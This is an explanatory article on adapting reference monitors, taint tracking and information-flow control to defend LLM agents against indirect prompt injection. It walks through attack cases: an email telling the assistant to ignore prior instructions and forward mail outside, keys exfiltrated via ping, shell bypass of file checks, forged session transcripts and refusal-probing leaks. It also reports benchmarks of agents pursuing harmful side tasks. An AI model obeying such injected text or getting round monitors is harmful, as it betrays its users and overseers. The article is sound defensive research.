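# Which Classic Systems Security Mechanisms Transfer to Guarding AI Agents

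## How AI agents act and what older security mechanisms assume

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop by ordinary software that carries out the actions the model requests. People use agents to answer email, book travel, pay bills and write code. In each of these jobs the agent reads text from strangers, some of whom write text meant to make the agent act against its user's interests.

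Operating systems have long run programs that may be buggy or malicious, and browsers run scripts from any website the user opens. The mechanisms that protect these systems do not rely on that code behaving well, and researchers are adapting five of them to agents. A reference monitor checks every security-relevant action against a policy (explicit rules on what may happen) before the action takes effect. Control-flow integrity restricts a program to execution paths fixed in advance from trusted information. A shadow stack is a protected second copy of a program's return addresses, which tell the processor where to resume after a function finishes. Information-flow control uses labels attached to data to restrict where the data may go. Taint analysis traces whether data from an untrusted or secret source reaches a security-sensitive action.

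Engineers built all five for conventional programs, whose instructions exist before they run. Agents work differently, and the difference starts with the loop.

### The agent loop

A language model only outputs text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for each possible next token; software samples one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes how developers turn this output into action. The software first adds descriptions of the available tools to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input. Tools are ordinary functions, such as one that reads a mailbox. The model then outputs either a plain-language reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Both are sequences of tokens,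 and the software tells them apart by their format. The model cannot run the function itself. The software runs the function or blocks the call, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. This cycle continues until the model outputs a plain-language reply.

That division of labour matters a great deal for security, because it leaves a place to put a check.

Each message in the context has a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the person's request, *assistant* for the model's own output, and *tool* for tool results. But before every query, the software flattens the messages into one string and keeps the roles only as markers in that string.

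Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. On the first pass, the context holds the system message, the tool descriptions and the request, and the model outputs a call to a function that reads email. The software fetches the messages and adds their text to the context. On the second pass, the model outputs a call to a function that sends email, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments. The software sends the email, the model outputs a short confirmation, and the loop ends.

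Suppose an outsider sent one of those emails, and a sentence in it tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. After the first pass, that sentence is in the same context as the user's request. If the model next outputs a call to send mail to the outsider, a basic agent loop executes it. The call is well formed and uses a tool that the task needs anyway.

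### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. Earlier work had mostly assumed a malicious user, but here the user is the victim. The attacker only needs to leave text where the agent will find it, such as on a web page or in an email. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. It also pointed out that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm.

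Attackers have since started using the idea. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

The underlying fault is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

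Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and that of the user who ran it, which it had "no way to keep them apart". A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its legitimate authority for the wrong purpose. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file, and it would use the matching capability for each write.

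An agent with access to a mailbox is also a deputy. Its permission to send mail comes from the user, but a hostile email can supply the recipient. The compiler's source code had separate routines for writing statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but a language model has no such routines.

### Instructions and data

Ordinary systems have faced attacks of this kind, and the best fixes separate instructions from data. The classic case is the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more input than a program has reserved room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and because programs and data share the same memory, the processor ends up running the attacker's bytes as instructions. Operating systems now apply a rule called W⊕X ("write xor execute"), which allows a region of memory to be writable or executable, but not both. Input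 is stored in writable memory, so the processor will not execute it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, treats the rule as foundational while acknowledging that attackers can still reuse code already in memory.

Prepared statements are a similar fix for databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives the example of someone who types `tom' or '1'='1` where a website expects a user name. If the application pastes this between the quotation marks of a query in SQL, the standard database language, the first quotation mark in the input ends the name early. The rest becomes a condition that is always true, so the database returns every account. With a prepared statement, the developer first defines the query with a placeholder for the name, then passes in the name as a value. The database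 then looks for a user literally called `tom' or '1'='1`.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database engine executes instructions and stores or looks up data as separate operations, so a fix can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the model receives both the request and the hidden text as tokens to continue from. Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, or mark the CV as data, but they are adding a distinction that the technology does not inherently have. David C concludes that prompt injection may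 never be fully mitigated, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises developers to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

Measurements inside models support the diagnosis. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. When they tested text whose style and marker disagreed, the classifiers' results matched the style. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as a user's request, even inside a marker for tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

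There is also a proof, though it needs careful reading. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal vectors alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

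where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors to 1 when the two distributions never overlap. Error-free recognition therefore requires zero overlap. At the model's input some overlap is certain, since the word "send" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. In the deeper layers, where vectors also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The results of Ye and colleagues are some reason to think the assumption holds for current models.

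The NCSC argument need not hold for every future design. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a modified architecture that rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word enters the model differently as data than as an instruction. Models built this way scored better on tests of separation, even without dedicated safety training. They still fall far short of W⊕X, because the rotated vectors pass through learned layers and the design does not guarantee how those layers will treat them.

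Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. Agents often have to follow instructions they find while working, such as a tool's documentation, so banning this outright would prevent a good deal of useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that hostile data can do harm without being obeyed. If the outsider's email gives a false completion date for Project X, the manager may well receive a false summary.

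The proof by Pant and colleagues explicitly exempts one arrangement that developers can build today, in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Security engineers begin by separating the parts of a system that must work correctly, called the trusted computing base, from the parts that need not. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines the term as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout, in which untrusted components send requests across a boundary and a reference monitor on the trusted side approves or rejects each one. In an operating system, the boundary is the set of system calls, which are the fixed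 services a program can request from the kernel, the system's core.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the language model as untrusted. Its threat model makes no assumption about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation. An attacker may control web pages, documents or tool outputs, and the model may attack the components that confine it, just as a hostile process may send a kernel any system call. The trusted computing base then consists of the operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the policy, the monitor and any machinery that tracks labels, and it excludes most tools.

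This changes what counts as a security failure. Security has held if the monitor blocks the model's request to forward the mailbox, even if the hostile email has taken over the model completely. The cause of the bad request does not matter, so the same defence covers requests that come from a mistake by the model or from a goal its developers did not intend.

Costa and colleagues start from a less strict position. They treat the model, the system message and the tool descriptions as trusted configuration, and assume the attacker can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. A defence proved under these assumptions may also work against a model that misbehaves without an attacker's influence, but that requires separate evidence.

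### Four assumptions

The classic mechanisms rely on four assumptions: the program is fixed in advance, a machine can check the required condition, the movement of data is observable, and enforcement is out of the attacker's reach. Conventional software mostly satisfies these assumptions, but agents do so less consistently.

Older mechanisms often assume a fixed program. The developer of an Android app picks permissions from a list, the user approves them, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent told to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then told to summarise the same issue. Commenting requires write access to one text box, while summarising requires no write access. Nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request. Control-flow integrity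 depends most heavily on this assumption, since it needs the list of legitimate paths before execution begins. The Project X task suits it because the request alone determines the order of steps (read, summarise, send), whereas a request to "deal with whatever these emails ask for" determines almost none of them.

A monitor also needs a condition it can evaluate. It can check "The recipient must be the manager's address" by comparing two strings, but "Do not share anything sensitive" depends on context that no formal policy language captures. User instructions and regulations tend to resemble the second rule. Formal policies also usually cover a defined set of actions, such as system calls, whereas agents combine tools as they go and open arbitrary web addresses. The problem is worst for agents that operate a browser by clicks and keystrokes, because those actions aren't labeled as payments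 and a rule about payments can't be applied to them directly.

Information-flow control and taint analysis require tracking where data goes. When a conventional program copies one variable into another, tracking software can copy the variable's security label too. Any part of a language model's context can influence its output, and no established method can determine which parts did. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe rule at present is to give the output the labels of everything the model read. For example, if an agent reads a hostile email from an outsider while preparing a summary for a manager, the summary is labeled as influenced by the outsider, even if the email didn't affect its wording.

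W⊕X works because the processor enforces it whatever input the program receives. A shadow stack likewise depends on the program being unable to overwrite the second copy of its return addresses. Some developers would rather have another language model judge whether each action looks safe, but text that can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the judge. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a monitor which correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and that attackers can search systematically for the inputs that make it fail.

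### Measuring attacks and defences

Researchers often test agent defences on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments, or suites, each with its own tools and dummy data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite and plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email.

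The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which gave 629 pairs. The workspace suite has grown since. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, lists 949 pairs for version 1.2.1, which works out at 35 goals. (Costa and colleagues count 36.)

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals, first version | Attacker goals, version 1.2.1 | Pairs, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
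| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, car hire) | 20 | 7 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 35 | 949 |

Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the environment afterward, for example to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further control in which AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. This tests whether the agent can achieve those goals at all, since an agent too incompetent to do so would otherwise look secure.

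The two most important measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and benign utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the defence in place and no attack under way. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both. AgentDojo also reports utility under attack, the share of task-and-attack pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no malicious side effects. An attack success rate covers only the attacks tested, and attackers who adapt to a defence may succeed more often.

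In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted text, then withheld the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, largely because many user tasks only read data while the attacks had to write or send something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The Project X task has the same problem. An agent that must email a manager needs a function that can also email an outsider, so a defence has to examine the address in the call.

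## Reference monitors: checking every action before it runs

A reference monitor can examine that address before the call runs. The idea comes from James Anderson's 1972 planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, which set three criteria. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, which is called complete mediation. The programs it governs must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works correctly. This last criterion is demanding, but the seL4 operating-system kernel meets it.

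*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three criteria to defences for agents. Rules in a system prompt fail all three, because the model may ignore them, injected text arrives through the same input and can override them, and nobody can establish their effect by inspecting a neural network. Models trained to favour the developer's instructions partly meet the first criterion and fail the other two. Software outside the model can meet all three, but only for the routes it covers, and the main difficulty is covering every route.

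### From request to verdict

A monitor intercepts a requested action, checks it against the policy, and then releases or blocks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that does this for existing agents without changing their loop.

FORGE records a session's history as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to any later node that may have depended on it. FORGE treats every model output as dependent on all the messages the model received.

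The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a database language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which suits influence that passes along a chain of events, and evaluating them always ends with a single answer. A policy for the Project X task, adapted from one in the paper, could look like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x) :- FromOutsider(x).
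Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Private(x) :- FromMailbox(x).
Private(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Private(y).
Deny(x)    :- SendsOutside(x), Tainted(x), Private(x).
```

The first two lines mark an event as tainted if it contains an outsider's text or depends on a tainted event. The next two do the same for private mail. The last line blocks any message to an outside recipient that carries both marks.

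Suppose the model has read the mailbox, including the hostile email, and now requests a call that forwards the top message to the outsider. FORGE suspends the call using code it inserted where the agent's software dispatches tools. It finds the model output that contained the request and waits until the graph includes everything that output depends on. It then collects facts about the call, the authenticated user and the graph, and runs the rules on them. The mailbox contents are private, an outsider wrote part of them, the call depends on them, and the recipient is outside the company, so the rules derive `Deny`. FORGE blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. If the rules had derived `Allow` and no `Deny`, the call would have run. If they had derived neither, a preset default would have applied.

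FORGE lets the summary for the manager through, along with any false completion date in it, because the manager is not an outside recipient. The policy can also block legitimate work. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an outside client, FORGE would have stopped that too, because everything the model outputs after reading the mailbox is both tainted and private.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this kind of drawback on AgentDojo by running two policies on the same monitor. The first follows the information-flow system of Costa and colleagues and blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted content. The second, which they call a provenance policy, checks each call for whether the user requested its effect and whether its recipient or other target came from an acceptable source. They used GPT-4o for the agent and ran each configuration five times on 97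 user tasks and 949 attack pairs. The runs below also used one of AgentDojo's built-in defences, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter (only tools chosen from the request) | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
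| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The last two rows use the same monitor, so the 29-point difference in benign utility comes entirely from the rules. Even the better policy lowers benign utility by about 21 points compared with no monitor. AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely requests the harmful call. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that FORGE had fully blocked, the provenance policy's attack success rate fell to 0.2%. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

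### Complete mediation

That last detail is a small failure of complete mediation. FORGE guarantees that a call never runs if the rules derive `Deny` for it. This guarantee requires that every relevant action reach the monitor before it takes effect and that the facts supplied to the rules match what happened. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the first requirement is not always met. For example, agent code that opens a raw network socket bypasses both the tool dispatcher and the web libraries that FORGE instruments.

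Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran each experiment in a fresh container with no internet access, then inspected the processes, files and session records it left behind. The products checked file paths inside the file tool, but when that tool refused a write, the agent could make the same write through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. An operating system prevents this by attaching the check to the process, so the same check applies whichever program makes the write.

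The experiments were part of a wider audit in which Li and colleagues looked for counterparts in current agents to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 were present with essentially the same behaviour, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. These totals deserve some caution because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' reading of documentation and designs. Experiments on 25 mechanisms mostly supported the analysis. Of those verdicts, 16 matched, 7 needed a more precise description and 2 changed category. The experiments covered one model and particular product versions, and they tested whether a boundary exists, not how often attackers get past it.

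The obvious repair is to send shell commands through the monitor as well. This is harder than it sounds.

### The semantic gap

A rule is usually about an effect, such as confidential data leaving the company, but a monitor on the shell receives a line of text. This difference between what a monitor can observe and what its rules are about is called the semantic gap. The gap is very wide in a shell because a command can have effects that its text doesn't show. For example, a command that starts a Python script may not mention the files the script will read or the sites it will contact.

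*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. An agent has access to a sensitive inventory file and a harmless status report. It uploads the report to GitHub's servers, copies the inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but the monitor should allow the first and block the third, because the report file now contains the inventory.

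Tether determines a command's effect by running it before deciding whether to allow it. The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system, so its changes do not touch the real files, and a local proxy holds its network requests. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into a vocabulary of 11 abstract actions, such as `copy` and `uploadNet`. It checks these actions against the policy, then either commits the changes and forwards the requests or discards everything. In the example, the `copy` action moves the label *Sensitive* from the inventory to the report. The third command produces the same `uploadNet` action as the first, but the file now has a label that the rule forbids, so Tether blocks the upload. Tether would still block it if the data were first copied through temporary files, because the label follows each copy.

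The translation is deliberately pessimistic. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having moved to the second. A search through every file on the disk counts as reading the secret ones, even if it prints nothing from them.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded sessions from two benchmarks of coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which some agents pursue a harmful side task alongside their real one. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 benign ones (4.7%). Fifty of those false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files. Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each action, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and raised false alarms on 9.7% of benign sessions.

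The perfect score covers only sessions within Tether's scope. That scope excludes sessions with background processes or database queries, which Tether can only block wholesale, and sessions in which the harm lies in the meaning of a permitted edit, such as sabotaged code in a file the agent was supposed to change. Sistla and colleagues put the share of sessions that require judging content at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena. They also refined the policy by running successive drafts on benchmark sessions, so the score is good evidence that a fixed policy can separate these attacks from the benchmarks' legitimate work, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody considered when writing the policy.

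*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) moves the monitor further out still, to the host computer, and runs the agent inside a microVM, a small virtual machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all cross the machine boundary as file operations or network requests, so none of them can avoid the check. Complete mediation then depends on the isolation layer and doesn't require the agent's developers to cooperate. But the semantic gap returns, because the monitor no longer receives the name of the tool or the role of each argument. It receives only a destination and some content, so it can apply only some of the rules that a monitor at the tool interface could. Hempel and colleagues regard checks at the two boundaries as complementary, which seems right, because the tool interface shows what an action means and the machine boundary catches actions that bypass that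 interface.

### Tamper resistance

A process in an ordinary operating system cannot rewrite the kernel that checks its requests. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) aims for a similar separation with the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which runs as a separate process and is the only route between the agent and its tools. The agent can request tool calls through ARM but cannot edit ARM's rules, its record of past events or the token that lists the session's permissions. ARM also keeps a log in which each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes.

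Chinaei did not attack the monitor to test this. The protection comes from how ARM is deployed, so a different deployment could remove it. If the agent also has a shell under the monitor's user account, the operating system may well let it stop the monitor's process or edit its files. The monitor is much better protected if the agent runs inside a virtual machine and the monitor runs outside it, because an attacker would first have to break out of the virtual machine.

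A monitor that relies on history also needs a history the agent cannot forge. The audit by Li and colleagues found that coding agents store each session's transcript in files that the agent's own tools can modify. When the researchers planted a forged record in a saved session and resumed it, all three products loaded the record as a message from the user. A policy that allows actions the user asked for, and relies on that transcript to check, would accept the forgery even with the monitor working as designed.

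### Verification

Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to examine. Two of the agent systems go further and use Lean, a programming language in which developers can also write mathematical proofs that the computer checks.

Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of Tether's policy engine, including that adding a permissive rule can never cancel a denial, that the order of the rules does not matter, and that a blocked action leaves the monitor's records unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled *Secret* never enters the agent's context if the session starts without any. This holds for every sequence of allowed actions, however long, which testing could not establish.

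The proofs start from the abstract actions, however, and they do not cover the software that derives those actions from system calls. Sistla and colleagues looked for errors in that software using randomly generated file operations and a language model told to get around the monitor. The attacking model had ten tasks, such as sending a secret file to an outside address. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps they found in the unproved software. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

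Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, apply Lean to permissions that run out with use. Suppose an agent's first permission is to delete file B once, and its second is to delete file A once. The monitor counts each deletion against the earliest permission that allows it, so the agent can delete A and then B. If a developer broadens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the legitimate deletion of B then fails. The broader permission also lets the agent delete A twice, which could be harmful.

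Agenra can certify that a policy change preserves every sequence of calls that worked before. In a test on 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke some. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often changes made in real maintenance would pass. A certificate also does not mean that the new policy is safe. For example, raising an agent's limit from one email to two preserves all earlier work, but it also lets the agent send a second email.

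At run time, the Lean core checks each call and deducts the permission before the tool runs. Python code translates the policies and carries calls to and from the core, and the guarantees depend on that code and on tools doing only what their descriptions declare. In one set of live trials, agents had to send the public part of a private report to a designated person. Injected text caused an unguarded agent based on the model Qwen to send the raw report in 15 of 20 attempts, and one based on Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra and a guard the researchers wrote by hand each reduced both counts to zero. Neither guard increased the number of tasks the agents completed under attack (5 of 20 for Qwen, 10 of 20 for Hermes).

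The trials also exposed the limit of verification. The original policy required the body of the email to be public, but did not require it to come from the tool that extracts the public fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the calls the agents had proposed, the verified monitor admitted five whose body came from another source, while the hand-written guard rejected all five. The proofs were correct, but the policy lacked a rule, which the researchers later added.

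### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies are out of reach however well engineers build the monitor. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch a single run of a program and can only let it continue or stop it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which rule out some identifiable bad event. Write a run as a sequence of actions $\sigma = a_1 a_2 \ldots$ and let $P$ be the set of runs that the policy permits. Then $P$ is a safety property if

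$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n \; \forall \tau : \; a_1 \cdots a_n\,\tau \notin P.$$

Every forbidden run reaches a point after which no continuation $\tau$ could make it acceptable. The monitor has to act before that point.

"Never email an outsider" is a safety property. So is "never push code before a security scan", which Palumbo and colleagues enforced on a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. "The manager eventually receives the summary" is not, because at any moment the agent might still send it. Sistla and colleagues point to another class of properties that a monitor cannot enforce precisely because they concern several runs at once. One example is "the agent would have chosen the same recipient whatever the outsider's email said", which is close to what people mean by resistance to prompt injection. A monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot check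 what the agent would have done if the email had been different. It can enforce a cruder rule, such as blocking every email to outsiders once the agent has read a stranger's text, but this also blocks some legitimate work.

Even for a safety property, the monitor may have to decide too early. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a software project. One step in the guide is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many honest guides include this step, so blocking the write breaks ordinary work. But allowing it may admit a script that steals a key, and the evidence appears only when the script runs.

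Kairos can therefore hold an action as well as allow or stop it. The agent sees the hook as installed, but the file exists only in a temporary layer. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy refuses that request, so Kairos discards the hook, which never reached the real project. Kairos can also hold network requests that change something and give the agent a placeholder reply. When the agent needs the real response, such as the contents of a web page, Kairos must decide at once. A monitor that can suppress an action and perform it later can enforce strictly more policies than one that can only allow or stop actions.

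Kairos first applies its policy, refusing any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control the action, such as a recipient or web address, match values from trusted sources and any sensitive data is cleared for the destination. It holds the rest for a separate decision-maker, by default a language model, which cannot overturn the policy's refusals.

On AgentDojo's 629 original pairs, with an agent based on GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of benign tasks, against 82.7% with no defence. A strict version that refused every action Kairos would have held had about the same attack success rate, but completed only 42.7% of benign tasks. So the security came from the policy, and holding actions for a later decision instead of refusing them let the agent complete more benign tasks.

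These numbers come from a single run of each configuration. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the test replaced the microVM boundary with an adapter that passed tool names and arguments to the policy. The real boundary would not reveal these, so the semantic gap that Hempel and colleagues describe was mostly absent from their own test. On a related benchmark, AutoDojo, attackers who rewrote their injections over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. Holding actions also works less well on open-ended tasks, where later steps often depend on the held action. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, utility under attack was 37.1% with Kairos, compared with a published 55.5% for an undefended agent.

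### Leakage through refusals

Blocking an action does not always end the attack, because the refusal itself can reveal information. In Chinaei's example, an attacker injects text that instructs an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux systems store password hashes. The monitor denies the read, citing permissions, which reveals that the file exists. The injected text then instructs the agent to email that fact to the attacker. The email contains no data from the file, so a monitor that tracks only returned data would not stop it. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. One refusal reveals little, but an attacker who has the agent try a hundred paths can learn which ones the system protects.

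ARM records the refusal as an event in its graph, links it to the next tool call, and blocks that call. Chinaei tested this on three hand-built attacks, including the example above, with no live model. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed them all. Each check took under a millisecond. The test didn't measure false alarms, and the link is only a guess that the refusal influenced the next call. An attacker can defeat it by waiting, and ARM can't distinguish an honest agent that tries something else after a refusal from a dishonest one.

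That last problem arises in practice, because useful monitors rely on agents learning from refusals. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on MALADE, a group of agents that assesses the side effects of medicines, with a rule that an agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries US drug-label data. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. FORGE blocked the first requests and explained why, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. ARM's rule would block the request for approval, because it comes straight after a refusal. On airline customer-service tasks, FORGE's refusals raised average success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. A vaguer refusal would leak less but also teach the agent less, and nobody has yet measured how best to balance the two.

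### Why the check carries over to agents

A reference monitor needs only two of the four assumptions behind the classic mechanisms: a condition that a machine can check, and enforcement that the agent cannot reach. It does not need a program fixed in advance. An operating system checks whether a process may open a file without considering the reason for the request, so the check stays the same when a language model replaces the process.

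The advantage shrinks the more a rule depends on what led to the action. A monitor can check "The recipient must be the manager" from the call alone, but to check "No outsider may have influenced this email" it must follow influence through the model. FORGE assumes that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. Kairos looks for matching values, which fails if the agent deliberately disguises them.

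## Where a monitor's policy comes from

A monitor enforces only the rules someone has written for it. A phone app's developer can write them once, because the app does a fixed job. An agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change along the way, so someone has to work out the right permissions from the request and revise them as the work proceeds.

An agent's standing permissions are too broad to serve as the monitor's policy. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can both read and export a company's records because the company uses it for several jobs. When a user asks for a summary of recent records, the agent doesn't need to export anything. But if injected text leads it to attempt an export, a check on its credentials alone will approve it. Least privilege, the old principle that a program should get only the permissions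 its job requires, has to apply to each request.

A monitor can enforce its rules exactly and still fail if the rules are wrong. For example, Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many shell commands but let `ping` run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which hidden text in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The check worked as written, but `ping` should not have been on the list of harmless commands. Administrators of ordinary systems make similar mistakes, but they can use one set of rules for years, while an agent may need new rules for every request.

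### A rule for the Project X task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a monitor whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. In their notation, a policy for the Project X task could look like this:

```
allow read_emails when { subject match ".*Project X.*" }
allow send_email  when { to == "manager@example.com" }
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a `forbid` rule overrides an `allow` rule. This policy lets the agent read the project's emails and send the summary to the manager. It blocks the call that forwards mail to the outsider and every call to a tool it does not mention, such as one that deletes files. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task, so it can carry on.

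The policy doesn't restrict the body of the email, so the manager may still receive a false completion date, or private mail that doesn't belong in the summary. If the tool has a separate `bcc` argument, the policy needs a condition on that too, or the agent can copy in the outsider. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's written replies and attacks that stay within the task's legitimate permissions, such as text that steers the agent towards one acceptable hotel over another.

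The policy for the Project X request is easy to write because the request specifies the topic and the recipient. Shi and colleagues use a harder example, in which the user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". At first, the request justifies only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent now needs permissions that nobody could have derived from the user's request.

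### Narrowing and widening

Progent has a language model draft the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any outside text. After each tool call, a model that hasn't seen the call's result decides whether the policy might need to change. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker may have written part of that result and influenced the proposal, so ordinary software compares the proposed policy with the current one.

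Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing of $P$ if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

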